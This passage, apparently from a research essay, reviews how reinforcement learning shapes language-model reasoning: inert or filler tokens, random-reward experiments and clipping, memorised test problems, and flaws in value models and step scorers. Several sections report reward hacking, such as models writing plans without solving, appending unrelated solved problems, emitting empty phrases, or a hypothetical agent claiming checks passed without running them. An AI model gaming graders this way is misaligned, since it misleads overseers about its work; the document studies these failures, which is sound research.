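If the probability of the eventual answer is 0.1 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on, the score is about 0.27, because the divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.53 (with logarithms to base 2) and applies to half of the cut-off points. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token, the score is 0. Cutting reasoning short can disrupt a model's predictions, but that would normally raise the score, so a score near zero is fairly good evidence that the text did not affect the answer.

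The second measure, sufficiency, concerns what a reader can learn from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the text and ask another model to follow the reasoning to a conclusion, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the model gives the same answer both times.

Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters separately on each of 40 puzzles and algorithmic tasks, using group-based training and a program that checked the answer. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. A different model, trained on the number puzzle Futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", as the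 candidate-combining models had.

The clearest exception was tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, where causal importance and sufficiency both reliably increased. Difficult competition mathematics followed a similar pattern, with accuracy rising from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Training on answers alone can therefore make reasoning more important when the model needs it to improve.

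Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly on the same tasks. This avoids the main weakness of the loan experiment, because these models were trained to answer without reasoning. The models trained to reason finished about 5 percentage points behind the direct ones on average on tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, and about 18 points ahead on the other tasks.

This is good evidence for inert habits. On the low-scoring tasks, the models wrote reasoning because the instructions asked for it, and they would have learned the task about equally well without it. But much of this text may never have been useful, since the tasks where reasoning had little effect after training tended to be those where it had little effect before. The term "vestigial" fits the 19 cases where reasoning's effect declined better than it fits text that had no effect from the start.

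None of this makes the text a ritual, because the program that scored the answers ignored what the reasoning said, so padding could not mislead it. The loan model earned points for its layout, but the instructions asked for that layout, and no particular argument earned extra points. The same text could become a ritual if developers used a judge model that read the reasoning and gave higher scores to attempts that looked thorough.

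### Two ways to make reasoning useful again

Yu and colleagues first tried to fix this by showing the model good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They took eight tasks with scores close to zero and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They then trained the smaller model to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers. The approximate scores after reinforcement learning were as follows.

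| Example solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them, so reasoning could help a great deal on these tasks. The model given no examples had not found a useful way to reason, but it still wrote something in the space for reasoning. A developer who saw only that this text was useless might wrongly conclude that the task did not require reasoning.

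The second remedy was to add either measure to the reward. This required no example solutions, and it raised both measures while leaving final accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removed paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. Rewarding causal importance encourages the model to make its answer depend on the text, but not necessarily to make the answer better. On tasks where the original model almost never succeeded, the extra rewards did not reliably improve accuracy.

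### Text after the answer is settled

Useful reasoning may also continue for too long. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often switch abruptly from tentative guesses to a stable, confident answer well before they stop writing. The remaining steps left the probability of the answer unchanged. Stopping at the switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

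The amount of surplus text depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity of two large models to predict their final answers. On a test of mostly factual recall, they could stop the models early and save up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy, but on hard science questions they could save at most 30%. The models changed direction or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the prediction from their internal activity shifted considerably. In these models, a passage that began with "wait" usually accompanied real uncertainty, though it may look like a mannerism.

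Agents can also settle on an action early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they altered the internal signal behind the decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

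An early answer can still be wrong, and later text may correct it. In a *VERS* (2026) experiment, a model's answer counted as settled once the model had given it at four consecutive paragraph breaks, typically after about 540 tokens. The model then wrote another 2,388 tokens on average if allowed to continue, and making it stop lowered its accuracy. The extra text can be useful even if it rarely changes the result, as with the habitual backup check.

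### Meaningless text that helps

The strongest evidence against dismissing odd or irrelevant text is that some models perform better with text that has no useful meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch on problems with formally checkable reasoning. Models trained on correct reasoning did significantly better than models trained on solutions alone. Models trained on corrupted reasoning, with steps unrelated to the problem, did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

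One explanation is that a model can only do a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. Extra tokens allow more computation, and later tokens can use the internal results of earlier ones. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore recommends treating reasoning tokens as a store for a computation in progress, which need not match the English meaning of the words.

Researchers have tested this with filler, such as a row of dots or a list of numbers that is the same for every question. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it. Later models often do. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) told models to answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% with no filler, 50% after rows of dots, and 51% after either the numbers from 1 to 300 or dummy Latin text.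 On a set of arithmetic problems, the effect of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 differed greatly between models.

| Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% |

The small change for GPT-4.1 could be chance, but the other changes are far too large for that. The same string of numbers therefore helps one model and harms another.

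In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found similar variation across 13 models, and the benefit also depended on the task and the kind of filler. Extra computation may not explain all of the benefit, because in one test it remained even when the filler tokens could not use information from the question. When they trained a model that could choose its own filler for multiplication, it settled within about 30 steps on lists of colours, fruits and radio-alphabet words. These lists gave it almost no advantage over answering without filler, and the training produced no lasting benefit. So training can make a model strongly favour one kind of meaningless text that barely helps it, even though such text is sometimes useful.

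Reinforcement learning can also produce text that people cannot read. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and two other models. The models' final answers were still clear. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar interruption or from losing readable text further on, but we should not assume the illegible parts are useless. Jose lists vestigial tokens as one of several possible explanations for the illegible text.

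A model can even reason in symbols that never had a meaning. In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a model trained to use invented tokens scored 90.6, against 92.6 for one that reasoned in ordinary text. Shuffling the invented tokens lowered the score to 82.8, so their order mattered. During training, one token became far more common than the others. The sequences containing it were useful, though it would look like a verbal tic in a list of word counts.

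Yu and colleagues' two measures help separate these cases. Text that helps a model compute but means nothing to a reader should have high causal importance and low sufficiency. Text that no longer affects the answer should have low causal importance, even if it sounds sensible.

### Odd words in OpenAI's models

Some of OpenAI's models keep using a few strange words in their reasoning. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" sometimes appear when the reasoning breaks down. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the complete sentence "Ear illusions." Such words can look like verbal tics.

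Other odd words did have meaning. During the training of o3, the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the task scenario. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to notice this, because the words look ordinary and their meaning changed during training. Models also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, for almost anything related to AI safety or testing.

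Sullivan and Koller suggest that such vocabulary appears because a reward for the answer alone does not limit how far the wording of the reasoning can move from ordinary language. They trained small models on school mathematics and found that the reasoning became harder for other models to follow when the task required new behaviour, but not when the model could already do most of the task. Copies trained with this reward from different random starts were also worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained on written examples. The word a model adopts may therefore depend on chance, even if the word then helps the model reach the answer.

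To find out whether "illusions" affects the answer, researchers could replay a trace from just before the word and compare accuracy when the word is kept, replaced with a neutral word, or removed. If accuracy fell only when the word was removed, the model would be using the extra token and not the word itself. If it also fell with the neutral word, the particular word would matter. If accuracy stayed the same in all three versions, and the model did not write the word again soon after, "illusions" would probably be a habit with no effect.

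## Training on rewards that carry no information

The models in the previous section wrote text that no longer mattered, but still earned rewards for correct answers. Some researchers have instead rewarded a model at random. This is the closest language-model counterpart to feeding pigeons on a timer, because nothing the model writes affects its reward. In theory, random rewards should therefore favour no behaviour on average, but one widely used model trained this way changed its behaviour considerably and scored much better in mathematics.

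### The coin-toss experiment

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, with random rewards. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution had a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1 instead of 0, regardless of its content. For comparison, they trained other copies with four different rewards. They tested the trained models on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

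| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Putting an answer in the required box | +13.8 points |

Only the coin-toss reward carries no information about whether an answer is right. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so rewarding them still encouraged largely correct reasoning. Random rewards also led to large gains when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. When the chance was zero, the model did not change.

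The effect depended on the model and the test. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the uninformative rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. Most of that benefit disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so small differences mean little.

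Random rewards also changed how the model solved problems. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained Python code, although it could not run code and had to make up the output. After training with random rewards, as many as 95.6% contained code. The untrained model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. If those two rates had stayed the same, the increase in code would have added about 10 points to the model's accuracy, or roughly half of the gain.

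That calculation could mislead if the model mainly wrote code for easier problems. Shao and colleagues therefore made the untrained model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, so writing code, or at least opening with that sentence, helped this model on this test.

### How clipping could strengthen a habit

The leading explanation for the increase in code is clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. These algorithms usually make several updates from one batch of attempts. Before each update, they divide a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the batch. With the usual setting of 0.2, clipping works as follows:

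- If the token came from an attempt with positive credit, the algorithm stops raising its probability once the ratio exceeds 1.2.
- If the token came from an attempt with negative credit, the algorithm stops lowering its probability once the ratio falls below 0.8.

While a token's probability is between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value, random rewards push it up as often as down, and the pushes cancel out on average. Clipping removes the upward pushes above this range and the downward pushes below it, so it tends to bring the probability back into the range.

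This range favours tokens that are already likely. In Shao and colleagues' example, a token with a probability of 0.85 would reach its upper limit at 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never blocks increases in that token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024.

To see how this could strengthen a habit, suppose a model starts 85% of its solutions with code and 15% with prose. The first few random rewards in a batch are equally likely to multiply or divide the odds of prose by 1.25.

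| Accidental shift | New chance of prose | Ratio for prose | Average effect of further random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards prose | 18.1% | 1.205 | Push back towards code |
| Towards code | 12.4% | 0.82 | None |

After the shift towards prose, the ratio for prose is just above 1.2, so clipping removes the effect of prose solutions with positive credit but not of those with negative credit. After the equal shift towards code, prose solutions with positive and negative credit both count, and their effects cancel out. The ratio for code stays between 0.96 and 1.03, so clipping never affects code solutions. Clipping therefore partly reverses accidental moves towards prose but not those towards code, and over many batches code becomes more common, whether or not it helps.

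To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. The steady rise in code disappeared, and accuracy did not improve on average. Two of the methods also reduced the number of updates eightfold, leaving less opportunity for change. The third kept the number of updates but made training erratic, and some runs still reached high accuracy. The paper first offered clipping as a hypothesis, but its February 2026 version presents it as the explanation.

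### Whether clipping is strong enough

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping is too weak to explain the gains. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because under random rewards the ordinary part averages to zero. Over n updates, the total of pushes in the same direction grows in proportion to n, while the total of random pushes typically grows in proportion to √n. Steady pushes one seventeenth the size of the random ones would therefore match them in total after about 17² = 289 updates, fewer than in Shao and colleagues' runs. It could take much longer, since 17 is the minimum ratio and the correction from clipping may not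 always point the same way.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are a stronger objection. The Qwen model often improved without clipping, and some runs with clipping got worse. Without clipping, the accuracy of a version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and accuracy fell sharply. The reason these results conflict with Shao and colleagues' is unclear. Chen and colleagues point to the prompt, saying that only theirs told the model to put its final answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues report using the model's official prompt, which includes that instruction.

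The two groups agree more about behaviour than about accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that the model's choices narrowed to fewer options with clipping and became more varied without it. This supports the idea that clipping can strengthen existing habits, even if it does not explain the higher scores.

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards misplace less of the credit that correct solutions should receive. If c of G solutions are correct, the expected loss is

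c(G − c) / G

With 16 solutions, the loss is 4 units when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But in both cases, the correct solutions lose all the credit an accurate check would have given them, so their average credit is zero however strong the model is. The formula may explain why training disrupts strong models less, but it does not explain why they improve.

### Memorised test problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem from MATH-500 and from LiveMathBench, a newer set, and compared how the models continued.

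| Result | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: reproduced the rest of the problem exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the correct answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench: reproduced the rest exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench: gave the correct answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A model that can complete half of the problems word for word has very likely been trained on them. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the Qwen model on them. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

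However, the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways. Their answers were often long decimals, which the model rarely got exactly right. Wu and colleagues therefore had to give partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with algebra or geometry might not help with long calculations, even if memory plays no role.

Memorisation and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues themselves suggest that clipping strengthens memorised answers because the model already gives them a high probability. In this account, training strengthens a behaviour through clipping, and that behaviour raises the score because it draws on memorised answers.

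*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for memorisation inside the model. As training continued, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to the model, while the full text, including the problems, became less predictable. The two did not diverge in Llama. This analysis used a model trained on wrong answers rather than random rewards, so it supports the memorisation account only indirectly. Yan and colleagues also found small gains on LiveMathBench, and the gains were on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest these gains came from better formatting or from abilities the model already had.

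Part of the gain may come from reversing the effect of a poor prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without its official chat template, and that training mostly brought its score up to that level. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of dummy Latin text before each problem, the untrained model solved 68.8% of them, nearly as many as after random-reward training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least raise scores more than a better prompt does without training.

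### Newer results and the state of the dispute

Memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. The experiments used two versions of OLMo2, one saved at the end of its main training and the other slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data. Both versions learned from the same stored solutions with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each set of solutions.

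| Source of the solutions | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 points | +4.5 points |
| Later version | +2.9 points | +13.7 points |

The later version gained more from both sets of solutions, so the effect depends on the model that learns as well as on the quality of the solutions. But the gains varied widely between runs. With the earlier version's solutions, the later version's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for more than 90% of the average gain of 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained an average of about 0.4 points. Identifying the best run also requires knowing the correct answers, so its score does not come from uninformative rewards alone.

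In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens. A later version of OLMo2 still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy on real problems when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy never exceeded 23%. Training probably strengthened a general way of responding to mathematical instructions. It could not have strengthened the answers to particular problems, because the prompts contained no real problems.

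Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards (*Checking the Checkers*, October 2026). They list clipping, memorisation and model strength as competing explanations, and consider the question unresolved because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping settings. One earlier attempt found no consistent improvement from random rewards, but according to Chen and colleagues it used a learning rate one fifth as high, shorter solutions and different training problems.

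The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Gupta and Joshi's review includes 46 studies that trained a model. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The random-reward experiments described here all trained models to write a single solution, not to act as agents over many steps.

### Why the stronger habit was not useless

The rise in code is clearer than the reason for the higher scores. Training made code more common even though the rewards never favoured it. The model already wrote code in most of its solutions, so its existing tendencies seem to have influenced which habit grew. Staddon and Simmelhag similarly thought that their pigeons' pecking came from normal feeding behaviour.

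The habit does not count as a ritual, because a coin toss gives the same average reward with or without code. Requiring code also raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 15 points. It may help less on new problems, though. Wu and colleagues found Python code in some of the solutions that the model seemed to have memorised, so starting with code may work partly by helping the model recall them.

The same habit can harm another model. When Shao and colleagues made two other models start with Python, the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, and that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Correct rewards can adjust a habit to suit the model, which random rewards do not do. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, its use of code rose sharply at first, then fell as its solutions in ordinary language improved.

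None of these experiments shows that random rewards can strengthen a habit that does nothing. To test this, researchers could count several stock phrases that don't affect accuracy, some common and some rare, throughout many training runs with and without clipping. If the clipping explanation is right, the common phrases should spread only when clipping is on.

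## How learned value and step scores rise without progress

Value models and process reward models usually predict success better than chance, but some of their scores are too high. An agent that favours high scores will find these errors as well as real successes, and training can turn the actions that lead to the inflated scores into habits.

### Picking the best-looking action

Suppose an agent can take any of ten actions, each of which gives it a 0.5 chance of success. A value model estimates each chance with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.65, because the largest of ten such errors averages about 0.15. The agent's real chance of success is still 0.5, so the apparent gain of 0.15 is only estimation error.

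The false progress here comes entirely from choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates, since the value model has no bias towards any action. Considering more actions therefore makes it worse. The apparent gain is about 0.06 with two actions, 0.25 with 100 and 0.32 with 1,000. It would be half as large if the errors in the estimates were half as large.

In 1993, Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described this problem in Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates an action's value partly from the highest-rated action that could follow it. An overestimate near the end of a task therefore spreads to earlier actions. If every state offers ten equally good actions and every estimate adds a new error of the same size, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.15 at the last choice, 0.31 at the one before it and 0.46 at the one before that.

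Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning (2010) keeps two sets of value estimates, each trained on different experience. It chooses an action using one set and takes that action's value from the other. In the ten-action example, the second set's error for the chosen action averages zero, so the apparent gain disappears.

PPO's critic estimates how well the policy does on average, so it avoids this calculation. But the policy still learns to favour actions whose advantages the critic overestimates, and an agent that searches with a value model directly picks the option with the highest score.

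*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of selection going wrong. A language model wrote up to 128 answers to each MATH-500 problem, and a reward model picked one. One version of the reward model was trained only on whether example solutions reached the right answer, while another was also trained on where the first mistake occurred.

| Answers to choose from | At least one is correct | Picked a correct one: trained on final results only | Picked a correct one: also trained on first mistakes |
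|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73.8% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 84.6% | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| 128 | 90.2% | 38.2% | 56.6% |

With more answers to choose from, the first version was more likely to have a correct one available, but it picked a correct one less often. This drop means that the very highest scores went disproportionately to wrong answers. Purely random scores would have kept the share of correct picks the same, however many answers there were.

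Agents can have the same problem when they search. In the online-shop experiments, Xi and colleagues tested an agent with half a billion parameters, which scored 30.5 after training on demonstrations. They then guided its search with an outcome reward model, which learns to predict the final result of a trace. The score fell to 19.5 when the search kept the best two partial traces and tried two actions from each, and to 8.0 when it kept eight and tried eight from each. With their own process reward model, AgentPRM, widening the search in the same way raised the score from 30.5 to 62.5. The outcome model may have done badly because it learned from complete traces but had to rate unfinished ones.

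Long traces are harder to score. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 tools and 15 machine-learning tasks from the competition site Kaggle. The tasks typically take 20 or more tool calls. One search method used a language model both to propose actions and to score partial traces. As the traces grew, the scores became inconsistent, and the search favoured failed branches over successful ones.

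In all three cases, the policy stayed the same and only the choice among its outputs changed. Training repeats the selection thousands of times and changes the policy after each round, so it can produce overrated behaviour that the original policy would almost never have shown.

### Paying for progress

The way a training program turns estimates into rewards also matters. Suppose the bug-fixing agent starts with an estimated 0.3 chance of success. The estimate rises to 0.5 when the agent opens the file containing the faulty function, then returns to 0.3 when the agent closes the file and forgets what it read.

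If the program rewards the agent with the current estimate at each point, the agent receives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, for a total of 1.1. Every further round of opening and closing the file adds 0.8, so two rounds add more than the single point for fixing the bug. If the program instead rewards the agent with the change in the estimate, the agent gains 0.2 when it opens the file and loses 0.2 when it closes it, so the loop earns nothing. Agents can also get stuck in loops for other reasons, so a loop in a trace doesn't necessarily mean the agent was rewarded for it.

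Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell explained when such payments are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They recalled a simulated bicycle that earned a reward for moving towards its goal and lost nothing for moving away, and so learned to ride in circles. Their solution adds a shaping term to the original reward R:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, including an estimate of the chance of success. By the theorem, any policy optimal under R′ is also optimal under R.

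The reason is easiest to see when γ = 1. Over a complete attempt, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The shaping terms then add up to

Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The agent's actions cannot change the potential at the start. The guarantee holds only if they cannot change it at the end either, so the potential has to be zero once the task is over, whatever the result.

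In the original bug-fixing example, the estimates were 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after finding the function and 0.9 after rewriting the line. The table shows what the agent earns with and without the end condition.

| | Shaping payments | Total if tests pass | Total if tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential drops to zero at the end | +0.2, +0.4, −0.9 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Potential stays at 0.9 | +0.2, +0.4, 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

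In the first row, every attempt earns its real reward minus 0.3, so the agent can earn more only by passing the tests. In the second row, the agent also earns more by finishing in a state with a high estimate. A failed attempt that ended with an estimate of 1.0 would earn 0.7 instead of 0.6.

### When a false rise never comes back down

Suppose the agent writes "all checks passed" without running any checks, and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the program follows the theorem, the agent earns 0.2 immediately. But it has to give back 0.7 at the end instead of 0.5, so writing the sentence adds nothing to its total reward.

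The agent loses the 0.2 again only if a real result arrives at the end. If the program has no real result and uses the last estimate as the final reward, the agent keeps the 0.2. The same can happen when an attempt reaches its step limit and the algorithm uses the critic's estimate in place of the missing reward. The theorem doesn't rule out these cases, because it preserves whatever reward the designers started with, even if that reward is a mistaken estimate.

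The later drop in value that offsets the rise must also count against the action that caused the rise. In PPO with λ = 0, the drop counts against submitting the change instead, so the false statement keeps receiving +0.2 until the critic learns from the results that the statement doesn't predict success. A process reward model that stays fixed during training never gets that correction.

The most extreme version is to reward a model for its own confidence. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports a mathematics run of this kind in which the reward rose throughout training, but accuracy collapsed after about 150 updates. The model had learned to give wrong answers confidently. When the model was instead rewarded for agreeing with the most common of 16 answers, training at first went as well as when it was rewarded for correct answers. It then also collapsed after 150 updates,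 because the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

### Planning without solving

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models mainly or entirely on step scores. The scores came from a process reward model trained on human labels for individual steps. This model scored 57.5 out of 100 on a standard test of finding the first mistake in a solution. That was slightly above the best earlier result the paper cites, so even a leading step scorer made many errors.

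The first runs credited each step with the sum of all later scores, as reinforcement learning normally does. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

The models had learned to write plans instead of solving problems. In one example, a model had to calculate a sum of three trigonometric terms. It wrote seven titled steps that described which identities might help and ended with an instruction to add the results, but it never calculated anything.

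In an invented example, an attempt has three planning steps that each score 0.6, followed by two incorrect solving steps that score −0.2 and −0.3. The sum rule credits a step with its own score plus all later ones. Cheng and colleagues' alternative, the minimum rule, gives the attempt's lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and zero to any later steps. The table shows the credits before the algorithm subtracts the average of other attempts.

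| Step | Score | Credit under the sum rule | Credit under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| Plan 2 | 0.6 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Plan 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Solve 1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Solve 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Under the sum rule, this failed attempt makes every planning step more likely and every solving step less likely. The minimum rule makes all the steps less likely, much as a check of the final answer would. In the experiments, the minimum rule kept training stable for more than 200 updates and raised average accuracy to 49.3%.

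The minimum rule still leaves an incentive to stop after planning. For example, an agent could give any of three answers, the last of which has two correct solving steps that each score 0.5.

| Answer | Total under the sum rule | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, then two incorrect steps | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Plan only | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Plan, then two correct steps | 2.8 | 0.5 |

A plan on its own scores higher than the failed attempt under both rules. Under the minimum rule, it also scores higher than the correct solution, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. The model therefore can't raise its score by padding an answer or by finishing one.

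The minimum rule probably delays the problem because the model learns to stop early only after it happens to write an answer that stops early. Under the sum rule, every failed attempt like the one above pushes the model towards planning and away from solving. With the minimum rule, the step scores still rose after about 270 updates while the rate of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used only step scores.

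By then, the models had also stopped planning. They wrote "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the problem and the text so far. A polite phrase contains no mathematical mistake, and its score can't reflect that no solution will follow.

A different flaw produced solutions with only one step. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average step score of other attempts from each step. If that average is 0.05, a ten-step solution loses 0.5 and a one-step solution loses 0.05, even if their scores were equal before the subtraction. The program recognised steps by the blank lines between them, so the model stopped writing blank lines, and the process reward model scored each solution as a single step. Subtracting an average for each token instead of each step removed this incentive.

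### Adding some checked answers

None of these rules fixes the underlying problem that a step score does not show whether the model has answered the question. The simplest remedy is to check some of the answers. Cheng and colleagues kept the minimum rule and the step scores, but also rewarded correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. Training was then about as stable as with checked answers alone.

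| Rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5% |
| Checked answers on all problems | 48.3% |
| Step scores only | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus checked answers on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

Most of the improvement from 49.3% to 53.3% comes from one 40-question test, on which correct answers rose from 24 to 33. The average on the other four tests rose by less than 1 point. (The five results for step scores alone average 48.3%, not the reported 49.3%.) Adding the checked answers raised the averages of two other models by 2 and 3 points. The better reason to add them is that they prevented the later collapse into empty answers.

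Step scores speed up learning, although using checked answers alone might seem even safer. The runs that used step scores reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the updates required with checked answers alone.

A small number of checks does not guarantee stable training, especially if the checks can be wrong. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. For 360 updates, none of the answers that passed the check were highly repetitive. At update 361, the checking program passed some long, repetitive answers, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving these answers no reward did not help much, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

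### More steps, fewer steps and repeated steps

Rahman and colleagues also trained a model to judge mathematical solutions step by step, explain each judgement in writing, and give a final verdict on the whole solution. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses and explain which was better, and rewarded them for making the same criticisms as people. In both projects, as in Zhang and colleagues', some rewards rose while the results got worse.

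| Source of the reward | What the model learned | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict of the step-by-step judge (Rahman and colleagues) | To add a solved, unrelated problem after its answer | Rose to the maximum | Fell to nearly zero |
| The verdict plus the share of steps judged correct (Rahman and colleagues) | To split easy steps into smaller ones | Rose steadily | Lowest of the four designs compared |
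| Step scores from two standard kinds of process reward model (Zhang and colleagues) | To repeat phrases | Rose quickly | Fell |
| Similarity to human criticisms (Wang and colleagues) | To repeat the same criticism | Rose | Fell |

One problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. The correct answer was 204. The model answered 2.5, then added a second problem, multiplying a small matrix by −½, and solved it correctly. The judge gave the whole response the maximum reward of 1.0. With no format rules, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates.

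This closely fits the definition of a ritual. The extra problem comes after the model has answered, so it cannot have helped the model find the answer. Training made the pattern common, and the judge gave a perfect score to a wrong answer that included it. But useless text alone would not make accuracy on MATH-500 fall from 79% to nearly zero. The model may also have stopped trying to solve the original problem, or the program that measured accuracy may have read the last answer instead of the first.

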